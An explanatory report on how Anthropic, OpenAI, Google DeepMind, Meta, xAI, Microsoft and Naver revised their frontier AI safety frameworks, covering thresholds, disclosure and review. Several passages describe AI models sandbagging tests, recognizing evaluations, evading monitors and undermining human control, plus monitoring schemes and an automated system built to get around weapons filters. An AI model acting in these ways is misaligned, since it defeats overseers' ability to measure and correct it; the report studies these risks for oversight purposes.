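Anthropic's additions in version 3.0 mostly concern disclosure. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report on its released models and the riskier of its unreleased ones. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. Previously, Anthropic had to publish only summaries of its Capability and Safeguards Reports, but now it must publish the Risk Report itself, with redactions to protect, for example, trade secrets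 or public safety.

Anthropic also changed what its reports must cover. Under version 2.0, the safeguards had to reduce risk to "acceptable levels". Now Anthropic must explain in a Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given the rival models. These changes could make the reports more candid than a simple statement that a model has passed, but they also let Anthropic report a high risk and go ahead without breaking the policy.

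The August 2026 Risk Report shows the detail involved. Its chapter on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, makes eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic supports each claim separately and then lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models might recognize tests more often than it believes. The chapter also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

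External review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. "Highly capable" roughly means able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, none of its models required an external review, though the company was already running trials.

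The rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. Reviewers must have experience testing models for dangerous abilities, and neither they nor their organisations may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may not have close personal relationships with anyone there, and their organisation's success should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. They receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They may publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

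The timing of the external reviews is a weakness. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report before they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). External reviewers receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so they may be criticising a decision that Anthropic has already made. Anthropic said it would try to move towards completing the review before the board and the LTBT consider the report. Version 3.0 also gives reviewers no right to inspect the company's systems, although Anthropic expects to answer their questions. In 2023, its early guess was that an ASL-4 developer would need external audits to verify its safeguards.

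The Frontier Safety Roadmap also takes over the old commitments' role of pushing Anthropic to develop safeguards. Anthropic credits the earlier RSP with pushing it to develop its ASL-3 filters, which block dangerous requests and answers. It wanted to keep that internal pressure without binding itself, so it describes the Roadmap's goals as public targets and "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them.

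At least some goals have produced results. One was to build an automated system that could find ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to do the same. Anthropic reported that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

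Version 3.0 also tightened the rules for reporting breaches. Staff can now send a report to any of several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must update the board every quarter on all reports of potential breaches, including unsubstantiated ones.

### The smaller changes of 2026

In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified the threshold for automated research and added that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy did not require it. Anthropic explained that it had always been free to pause, and it used that freedom for its release pause in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The 2023 policy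 required Anthropic to hold back when its safeguards lagged, but under the current policy the public depends on Anthropic's willingness to do so, unless the conditions about rivals apply.

Version 3.1 also changed the internal review of Risk Reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each report. It now promises to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which doesn't guarantee that the reviewers are separate from the people who wrote the report. In version 3.2, Anthropic strengthened external review by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and requiring that the Trust approve the reviewers.

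In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new text, kept in version 3.4, a model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now a barrier to such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The model must enable this team to complete the whole process, from design to use.

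This change made the threshold harder to cross in one way and easier in another. A model that gave significant help but could not replace the specialist could have crossed the old threshold but does not cross the new one. However, the new threshold covers weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19, so a model could now cross it by enabling a less destructive weapon than the old one required. Anthropic said it made the change because the new threshold better tracked the threat it was concerned about. It did not say whether it expected models to reach the threshold sooner or later as a result.

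Version 3.3 also changed when Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model between Risk Reports. Anthropic must now do so for a model it uses only internally if the risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. Under version 3.0, a greater risk from chemical or biological weapons could trigger this duty for an internal model, but it no longer does. The changelog describes the revision only as refining the company's approach.

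Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current after updating its policy page on 2 December 2026, loosened one internal check. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the other cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. This security concern is plausible, but the change also means that fewer staff can compare the full report with the public version and object if the public version leaves out so much that it ought to go to external reviewers.

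A Risk Report now describes Anthropic's models and activities as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report can therefore omit a model released between those two dates, though Anthropic must still publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic wanted to make the reports more thorough without having to add recent developments at short notice. The policy also now specifies that Anthropic can divide a report among several external reviewers as long as every part goes to at least one of them, so no single reviewer needs to see the whole argument.

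The tightening in version 3.4 was modest. Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in the public version of a report and aim to give a brief reason for it. The company noted that its previous Risk Report already met this standard, so the change made an existing practice mandatory.

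## What has changed in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework once. The December 2023 beta gave each model a risk score and set a maximum score for release. Version 2, published in April 2025, replaced the maximum score with a judgement about whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category and added rules for models that might misbehave inside the company. OpenAI appears not to have amended the text since, but it has announced many new safety measures in other publications.

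### From risk scores to capability thresholds

In the beta, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It planned to score each category twice, first without safeguards and then with them. It could deploy a model only if the scores with safeguards were medium or below, and develop it further only if they were high or below.

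For example, a model was high risk if it could help anyone with basic training in biology make a weapon. OpenAI could still release it if safeguards reduced the risk to medium, meaning the model might help experts but not beginners.

OpenAI planned to get the second score by repeating its capability tests with the safeguards switched on. The blog AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called this method totally inadequate. Safeguards usually work when a tester just asks a dangerous question, but a determined user can often get around them. OpenAI called the approach "flawed" when dropping it.

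OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do before any safeguards are applied. A model is High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. This is surprising, because previously only models rated medium or below could be deployed.

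The safeguards for a High model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff identify the plausible ways a deployment could cause such harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure them and how well they must work. They record the results and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

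Version 2 uses a better method than the beta but sets a vaguer limit. The beta described what a medium-risk model could do, so a reader could compare a released model with that description. Version 2 doesn't define how small a risk must be to count as "sufficiently" minimized. AI Lab Watch objected that the phrase would fit any level of capability, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

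Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models. This comparison makes the change sound larger than it was. The beta framework's limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards, while version 2's High label applies to its risk before them, so the same model could be medium under the beta and High under version 2.

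The rule on further development became stricter on paper. Under the beta, OpenAI needed safeguards ready by the time a model became Critical, but could continue development that improved safety. Under version 2, it must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified standards for safeguards and security controls at that level, with no stated exception for safety work. OpenAI had not yet written those standards, so the length of any halt would depend partly on how quickly it wrote them and how demanding it made them.

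### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

Version 2 introduced five criteria for tracking a capability. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. The harm must be severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools available in about 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

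The fixed date is useful because OpenAI can't stop counting an ability as dangerous merely because rival models have it too. (OpenAI did reserve the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.)

Applying the criteria split two of the beta's four categories.

| Danger in the beta | Place in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked Category |
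| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Research Category |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| Autonomy: AI research | Tracked Category, as AI Self-improvement |
| Autonomy: surviving and replicating | Research Category, as Autonomous Replication and Adaptation |
| "Unknown unknowns" | No separate process |

Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds. They include Long-range Autonomy, Undermining Safeguards, and Sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in tests. OpenAI promised to study these categories, develop tests for them and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It also listed a potential response for each category. If a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI could assume a cautious upper estimate of its real ability.

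Moving replication to this list loosened the framework. Under the beta, a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction was rated critical, so OpenAI could not develop it further without adequate safeguards. Under version 2, OpenAI may respond to the risk by making replication a Tracked Category. OpenAI explained that it did not yet understand the threat well enough to track it. Anthropic had downgraded its own replication threshold six months before version 2.

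OpenAI justified moving nuclear weapons to a different category by saying that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that fissile material is hard to obtain. It said it could not fully study the risk outside a classified setting but would continue to train its models to refuse dangerous requests.

OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion was more controversial. The beta rated persuasion risk as critical if the model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI said would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nation states. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that many of the problems with persuasion needed society-level solutions and that persuasion did not meet its criteria, but did not say which criterion it failed. OpenAI would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of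 misuse.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that society could not hope to deal with a model at the old critical level and that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

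In the same article, an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. AI Lab Watch also thought the removal seemed right, although it remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. The researcher gave good reasons not to set a threshold, but OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category and continued to develop tests for it. It did this for part of the old category, since the new Research Categories mention deception and social engineering, which the beta had placed under persuasion.

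### How the remaining thresholds moved

OpenAI raised some thresholds and lowered others.

For biological and chemical weapons, the beta counted a model as high risk if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat, even a weak one. OpenAI had called such weak threats a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. In version 2, help for experts counts only toward the Critical threshold, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. The High threshold now covers help for novices with known threats. AI Lab Watch pointed out that it is unclear whether a model would have to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to meet the High threshold.

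The beta's critical level for AI research required a model to do research fully autonomously, such as finding and validating a way to halve the computing power needed for a task. Version 2 requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. A model would probably cross the old threshold before the new one.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity, by contrast, became easier to reach. In the beta, one way a model could reach it was by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In version 2, a model only has to do this "in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI used the version 2 wording when it assessed Astra in 2026.

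### What OpenAI tightened

The beta's one sentence on misalignment required dependable evidence that a critical model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. In version 2, a model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. OpenAI was concerned that a model with these skills that could also act alone for long periods might evade the company's monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track.

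OpenAI can meet the requirement by establishing one or more of five claims:

- the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself
- it reliably applies human values in new situations
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm
- human and AI overseers would catch and stop it
- it lacks the access it would need to cause the harm.

For oversight, OpenAI suggested training an agent to misbehave and checking how often the monitors detect it.

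AI Lab Watch considered the attention to internal use much better than the old sentence, but doubted some of the proposed evidence. Tests of behaviour can't rule out a model that behaves well during testing but later, on a rare occasion, does something catastrophic. The trigger is also narrow. A High rating in AI Self-improvement requires only stronger security, although OpenAI would presumably want to make wide internal use of a model that can speed up research.

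OpenAI also specified that the framework covers significant new agents it uses only internally, and existing models if it changes the conditions of their use, for example by releasing their weights. Models with High capability need regular third-party security audits. Staff can report possible violations of the framework, and OpenAI promised to track and investigate these reports.

The beta required OpenAI to make results visible internally. Version 2 also requires it to publish information about its tests and its reasoning for major deployments. OpenAI had already published such findings for models including GPT-4o and o1, so the new requirement turned an existing practice into a commitment.

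### What the changelog left out

Zhu counted 42 material changes, of which 30 weakened or removed a commitment, 2 strengthened one, and 10 introduced a new one. Zhu found that OpenAI's changelog and announcement together clearly identified 18 of the changes, partly identified 14, and left out 10.

The table compares seven provisions with OpenAI's twelve-item changelog.

| Subject | Beta | Version 2 | Changelog |
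|---|---|---|---|
| Access for outsiders | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it, "when available and feasible" | No entry |
| Checks on test results | Audits by qualified, independent third parties | The same discretionary clause | No entry |
| Models made from other models | No stated exemption | Ordinarily no further safety measures if the original was below High | No entry |
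| When to test | Before, during and after training, including after effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it | No entry |
| Versions to test | Include versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Include a version that rarely refuses, with fine-tuning where appropriate | An entry promising "more detail", which does not mention the narrower duty |
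| Regular risk reports | Monthly, to the leadership and the board | No equivalent | A general entry on governance |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | No equivalent | "Deprioritize safety drills" |

The changes in the first two rows turned firm promises into options. AI Lab Watch called the new wording on third parties "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored its promise of audits. It also reported that OpenAI had not tested fine-tuned versions as promised. In these cases the revision may have changed what OpenAI wrote more than what it did, but outsiders lost a written promise they could hold the company to.

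The third row comes from a footnote about models that OpenAI makes from an existing one by distillation (training a smaller model on its answers), fine-tuning (training it further) or quantization (storing its numbers less precisely). If the original model was below High, the new one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that it is significantly more capable. The rule is reasonable for smaller copies, which are usually weaker than the original. It is riskier for fine-tuning, which can add unexpected skills that OpenAI might not notice unless it tested for them.

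The footnote's exemption matters less for OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cybersecurity, so the exemption should not apply to the cyber risks of models made from it.

Version 2 also no longer mentions the Preparedness team, which under the beta ran the tests, forecast risks and wrote the monthly reports. OpenAI could therefore reorganise the team without amending the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained.

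### How people judged the rewrite

OpenAI gave several reasons for revising the framework. It expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon, so it needed to plan safeguards as well as measure abilities. It was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. It also cited the growing number of companies building frontier models and what it had learned from a year of work on safety frameworks, including those of other developers.

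Experts were divided on the update. According to Goldman and Kahn, several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily, making the risk categories clearer, and putting more emphasis on replication and on models that evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall that it had updated the document.

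Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it useful for companies to share how they handle risk, but worried that they might lower a risk's priority just as their models came close to posing it. She also criticised the focus on "frontier" models. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause about rivals as evidence that competition governed the company's decisions.

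AI Lab Watch called the new framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". Both judgments can be true, because OpenAI had explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together while leaving itself more freedom to decide what was safe enough.

### New rules without a new version

In version 2, dated April 2025, OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but did not promise to publish the outcome. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. But when OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that threshold, it still linked to version 2.

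By then OpenAI had begun to add rules outside the framework. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that the company would create a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced security specialists. OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that what it learned from the council would directly inform its evaluations and safeguards, but the framework does not mention the council.

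In August 2026, OpenAI went further by adding requirements for stronger isolation of systems that run code written by its models, and for more evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes possible problems to automated investigators. It also pages staff for the most serious alerts, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

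This is a specific rule about when to stop, which a reader might expect to find in the framework. It also requires a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models it monitors. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates the share if the machine includes computing power that OpenAI uses for other work.

In its September announcement about Astra, OpenAI set out the "safeguards required for critical capabilities", a standard it had not written in version 2. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure workspace at OpenAI, discussions with employees and a process for resolving disputes. This gives outsiders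 more access than version 2 guarantees, but it is a pilot, and OpenAI could end it without amending the framework.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for every stage from research to public release, including sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring and incident response. Many of these safeguards concern subjects that the Preparedness Framework covers. Most of these additions tighten OpenAI's rules, but they are spread over separate posts with no common version number or changelog. If OpenAI later dropped one, readers might notice only by comparing its posts.

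## What has changed at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Naver?

These five developers issued ten of the nineteen revisions. Google DeepMind took numbers and names out of its framework in September 2025, then mostly tightened it in April 2026. Meta replaced a rule against releasing dangerous models with conditions for releasing them. xAI replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty with general criteria. Microsoft now promises to discuss its framework every year instead of every six months, and Naver dropped a rule that tied the timing of its tests to improvements in performance.

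### Google DeepMind's first two versions

Google DeepMind (2024) announced its framework in May 2024, calling it exploratory and aiming to implement it fully by early 2025. It set capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (using AI to build better AI).

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025. The announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), emphasised stronger security. The new *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended a security level for each misuse threshold, using RAND's scale for protecting model weights. It also required a safety case for every misuse threshold a model reached. A safety case is a written argument that safeguards have reduced a model's severe risks to an appropriate level. Version 1.0 had included a similar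 process for only one level of safeguards.

Google DeepMind removed autonomy as a separate area, explaining that most of the advanced risk was covered by a new section on "deceptive alignment", meaning AI systems that purposefully undermine human control. The section had two thresholds. A model reached the first if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that the company couldn't rule out a serious loss of control. An automated monitor would then check the model's written reasoning. If the model could do the same even while being monitored, it reached the second threshold, for which Google DeepMind had no safeguard but said it was researching one.

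### Version 3.0: fewer numbers and no named councils

The table follows some of the main provisions through the next two revisions.

| Subject | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research | Progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | As in 3.0 |
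| Help with major cyberattacks | Costs fall by "an order of magnitude or more" | Enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | As in 3.0 |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Exploratory threshold | As in 3.0 |
| Models that undermine human control | Exploratory section with two thresholds | Two thresholds, "illustrative only" | One threshold, with periodic risk assessments |
| Who reviews safety decisions | Bodies "such as" three named councils | "the appropriate governance function" | As in 3.0 |
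| Available safeguards are not sufficient | May put "deployment or further development on hold" | No such sentence | No such sentence |
| Recommended security for weapons and cyberattack thresholds | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 | "Security Level 2+" |
| Keeping the framework current | Review "periodically" | "updated at least once a year" | "reviewed at least once a year" |

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed the number from its threshold for AI research and made two other changes to it. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress. Version 3.0 keeps only "has been used", so a model that could speed up research doesn't count until someone has used it to do so. Version 3.0 also replaced the fixed baseline of 2020 to 2024 with "historical rates". If AI makes research a little faster every year, those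 rates will come to include years that AI had already sped up, and the threshold will become harder to reach.

The "2x" was only an example, and there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress. Zhu still counts its removal as a weakening, because the definition no longer has a number to measure against. The number would have helped outsiders, because Google DeepMind also said it might judge whether this threshold has been reached partly from information about its own progress in accelerating research, which few people outside the company can see.

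The loss of the three councils seems less significant on a close reading, because version 2.0 named them only as examples of bodies that would approve the company's response when a model came close to a threshold. It listed the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council, but the words "such as" and "and/or" left Google DeepMind free to choose among them or use another body. However, version 2.0 also gave the AGI Safety Council a definite duty to periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. In version 3.0, no named body has that duty.

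Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind called the threshold exploratory but applied the same approval process to it as to its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

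Google DeepMind's approach to misalignment became more tentative. In version 2.0, the company believed that monitoring a model's reasoning was "an effective mitigation" at the first threshold, and it described tests in which a red team would check whether the monitor could catch a model's malicious behaviour. In version 3.0, it called monitoring "one possible mitigation", removed the tests, and set no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

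Other parts of version 3.0 were stricter. Google DeepMind had previously required an approved safety case only before releasing a model to the general public with few restrictions. Version 3.0 required one before any external deployment, and before large-scale internal use of a model that reached a threshold for AI research. It also dropped a warning that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. However, a new provision let Google DeepMind consider rivals' models when judging how much risk its own would add.

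### Version 3.1: lower thresholds and higher security

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are below its Critical Capability Levels and cover "significant but not severe" harm. Google DeepMind quantifies neither "significant" nor "severe", whereas OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage.

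One tracked level concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it needs safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk, and internal approval before external deployment. The framework previously required none of these steps for a model just below the critical level. Google DeepMind requires a safety case only at the critical levels.

The other tracked level, Stealth and Situational Awareness, has almost the same definition as the first misalignment threshold in version 3.0. For that threshold, Google DeepMind wrote only that monitoring "may be applied". It must now periodically assess the misalignment risk from a model that reaches this level, including the risk from high-risk internal use, and add safeguards if it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable.

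Google DeepMind has removed its second misalignment threshold, which covered models that can evade monitoring. The framework's list of changes includes merging misalignment with AI research, but not removing this threshold. The threshold had no safeguards attached, but it marked the point at which the company would need safeguards it did not yet have.

Security Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks, a dedicated team for insider threats, checks for tampering with training data, and simulated attacks by capable adversaries. The level applies to the critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but it is only a recommendation, since Google DeepMind can accept other security it judges adequate.

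Some of Google DeepMind's changes are harder to classify. The company replaced "large scale" internal deployment with "high-risk" internal deployment, such as using a model to automate AI research or build internal security systems. The new term can cover a small, dangerous project but leaves out wide use that the company considers safe. The company also allowed itself to skip the full capability assessment before low-risk external deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk.

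On balance, the revision tightened the framework. Zhu found that it strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. In one of the looser provisions, a promise to review the framework every year replaced a promise to update it. This change may be sensible, because a duty to update could lead to pointless edits, but the list of changes omits it. The list does mention a new description of the internal governance structure, but that description is one paragraph long and names no council or officer.

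According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 was the only one that the company published without a press release. Google DeepMind therefore gave little publicity to a revision that mostly made its framework stricter.

### Meta: from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta rates its models against threat scenarios, which describe how AI could lead to a catastrophe. In one, a small group without much skill becomes able to carry out complex biological work. The table compares the ratings in Meta's first framework (Meta, 2025) with those in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026.

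| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model Critical | It would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | The same, or its continued development could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario |
| Response to Critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| What makes a model High | It gives "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario without enabling it | Its deployment could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario |
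| Response to High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |

The headings make the change look larger than it was. Under "Do not release", the original framework already required staff to reduce a High model's risk to moderate levels, and Meta was willing to release moderate models. "Stop development" could also be temporary. Meta would pause while it investigated whether other barriers to the catastrophe remained. If it found some, it would add new threat scenarios to the framework and rate the model again.

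Even so, Meta's stated default has changed from withholding a High model to deploying one if its safeguards are good enough. The old framework allowed only "a small number of experts" to use a Critical model and only a core research team to use a High one. The new framework calls for "heightened access controls" without specifying who may have access.

Meta made the trigger for Critical easier to reach. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that it was an essential controlling factor, but now it only has to "substantially contribute" as a material one. Meta also made one of its cyberattack scenarios less demanding. The original involved breaking into a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection, while the new one involves a network with security typical of its kind.

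To deploy a High or Critical model, Meta must define, implement and validate safeguards that reduce its risk to that of a model rated moderate or lower. The definition of one kind of Critical model includes a risk that Meta cannot mitigate in the proposed deployment. Meta cannot meet the condition for such a model unless it changes its deployment plan, so the old prohibition still applies to it in practice.

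The conditions are unusually specific for a safety framework:

- **Cyberattacks:** Meta gives a model a set of simple hacking exercises and up to ten tries at each. If it succeeds on at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not deploy it as planned until it has completed harder tests.
- **Chemical and biological weapons:** Meta needs strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack. For example, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test using information that could help someone develop biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers try to get around its safeguards.
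- **Loss of control:** Once a model passes certain capability tests, it should score at least 40% on MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents.

Some of these figures are lenient. A model could meet the second BioTIER figure even if attackers got unsafe answers to 60% of the questions. Meta calls the BioTIER and loss-of-control figures illustrations that it may revise, and says it may require more where the risk is higher.

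Meta also added loss of control as a risk domain, focusing on whether it can still evaluate a model before deployment and monitor it afterwards. It listed radiological and nuclear risks, and AI systems that control drones or other machines, as subjects for further research. Meta promised to publish a preparedness report with each major release, explaining its tests, safeguards and reasons for deployment. It will also publish a description of how its models should behave and test whether they do. Meta will regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from using its models internally and share summaries with the authorities "as appropriate".

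Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". This is a fair description of the additions, but the announcement does not mention the new response to a High rating, which Meta states plainly in the framework's change log.

The same log is less reliable about which models the framework covers. In early 2025, Meta substituted a narrower definition without changing the version number. The log omits that change and compares the new rule with the narrower definition.

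### xAI: a late policy and a lost limit

xAI published two drafts of its framework in February 2025, the second of which weakened one commitment. It had said that it would publish an updated policy within three months. That date passed in May without one, and the next version appeared on 20 August, about three months late. Until then, xAI had only a draft, although it had agreed in Seoul to publish a framework by the summit in February.

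In the August version, xAI weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards by trying to break them. Two days later it replaced the file without changing the date. Zhu found one difference between the two files. The new one no longer listed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute, among the organisations that helped to identify topics for xAI's biological weapons filters. This did not change any commitment, but readers of the new file would not know that such an institute had been involved.

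xAI issued its next version on 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect, and renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It was a smaller revision that mostly added or strengthened commitments. As its criterion for deploying a system, the December text set "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". xAI planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks.

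xAI instead removed the MASK limit six months later. In June 2026, it wrote that it applies acceptance criteria to each "systemic risk", the European Union's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, and to the overall risk. The criteria incorporate "a margin of security", but the sentence that replaced the limit contains no number.

The old limit was very weak, since a model that lied in 49 out of 100 test cases would have met it. The new criteria also cover more than dishonesty. But anyone able to run MASK on an xAI model could have checked whether it met the old limit, while outsiders cannot check a general promise to decide whether risks are acceptable.

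xAI published no account of this revision or of its other three, so readers don't know whether it dropped the limit because the benchmark had stopped being informative or because a model was likely to fail it.

### Microsoft and Naver: changes to the timetable

The February 2026 version of Microsoft's framework requires the company to discuss possible improvements "at least every twelve months", instead of every six. Microsoft describes the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without mentioning that the new cadence is slower. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to assessing their frameworks at least once a year. If Microsoft was referring to this obligation, it lowered a voluntary promise to the legal minimum.

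Moving to a yearly schedule loosened Microsoft's framework but tightened Google DeepMind's and Meta's, which had started with no fixed interval.

Naver mainly changed when it tests its models. In 2024, it aimed to evaluate them every quarter, and sooner if performance had increased sixfold. In version 2.0, published in July 2026, it replaced this performance-based rule with separate criteria for a system's context, use and impact, a change it explained in its press release. It now assesses a system's impact before launch and evaluates the system again afterwards.

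Naver's new approach may work better for a company whose AI runs inside many products, because even a modest model can do harm in a sensitive setting. However, a sharp rise in a model's ability no longer triggers an earlier test on its own. This matters most for a model that Naver is still developing and has no immediate plans to launch.

### What the revisions have in common

Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver all removed numbers that had helped determine when a rule applied. Anthropic did the same when it dropped its fourfold trigger for testing, and OpenAI when it stopped requiring a test after each doubling of effective compute. Many of these numbers had obvious faults, but even a poor number lets an outsider argue that a company has crossed its own threshold. If the test is instead whether progress is "substantially accelerating", the company can usually say no without contradicting its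 framework.

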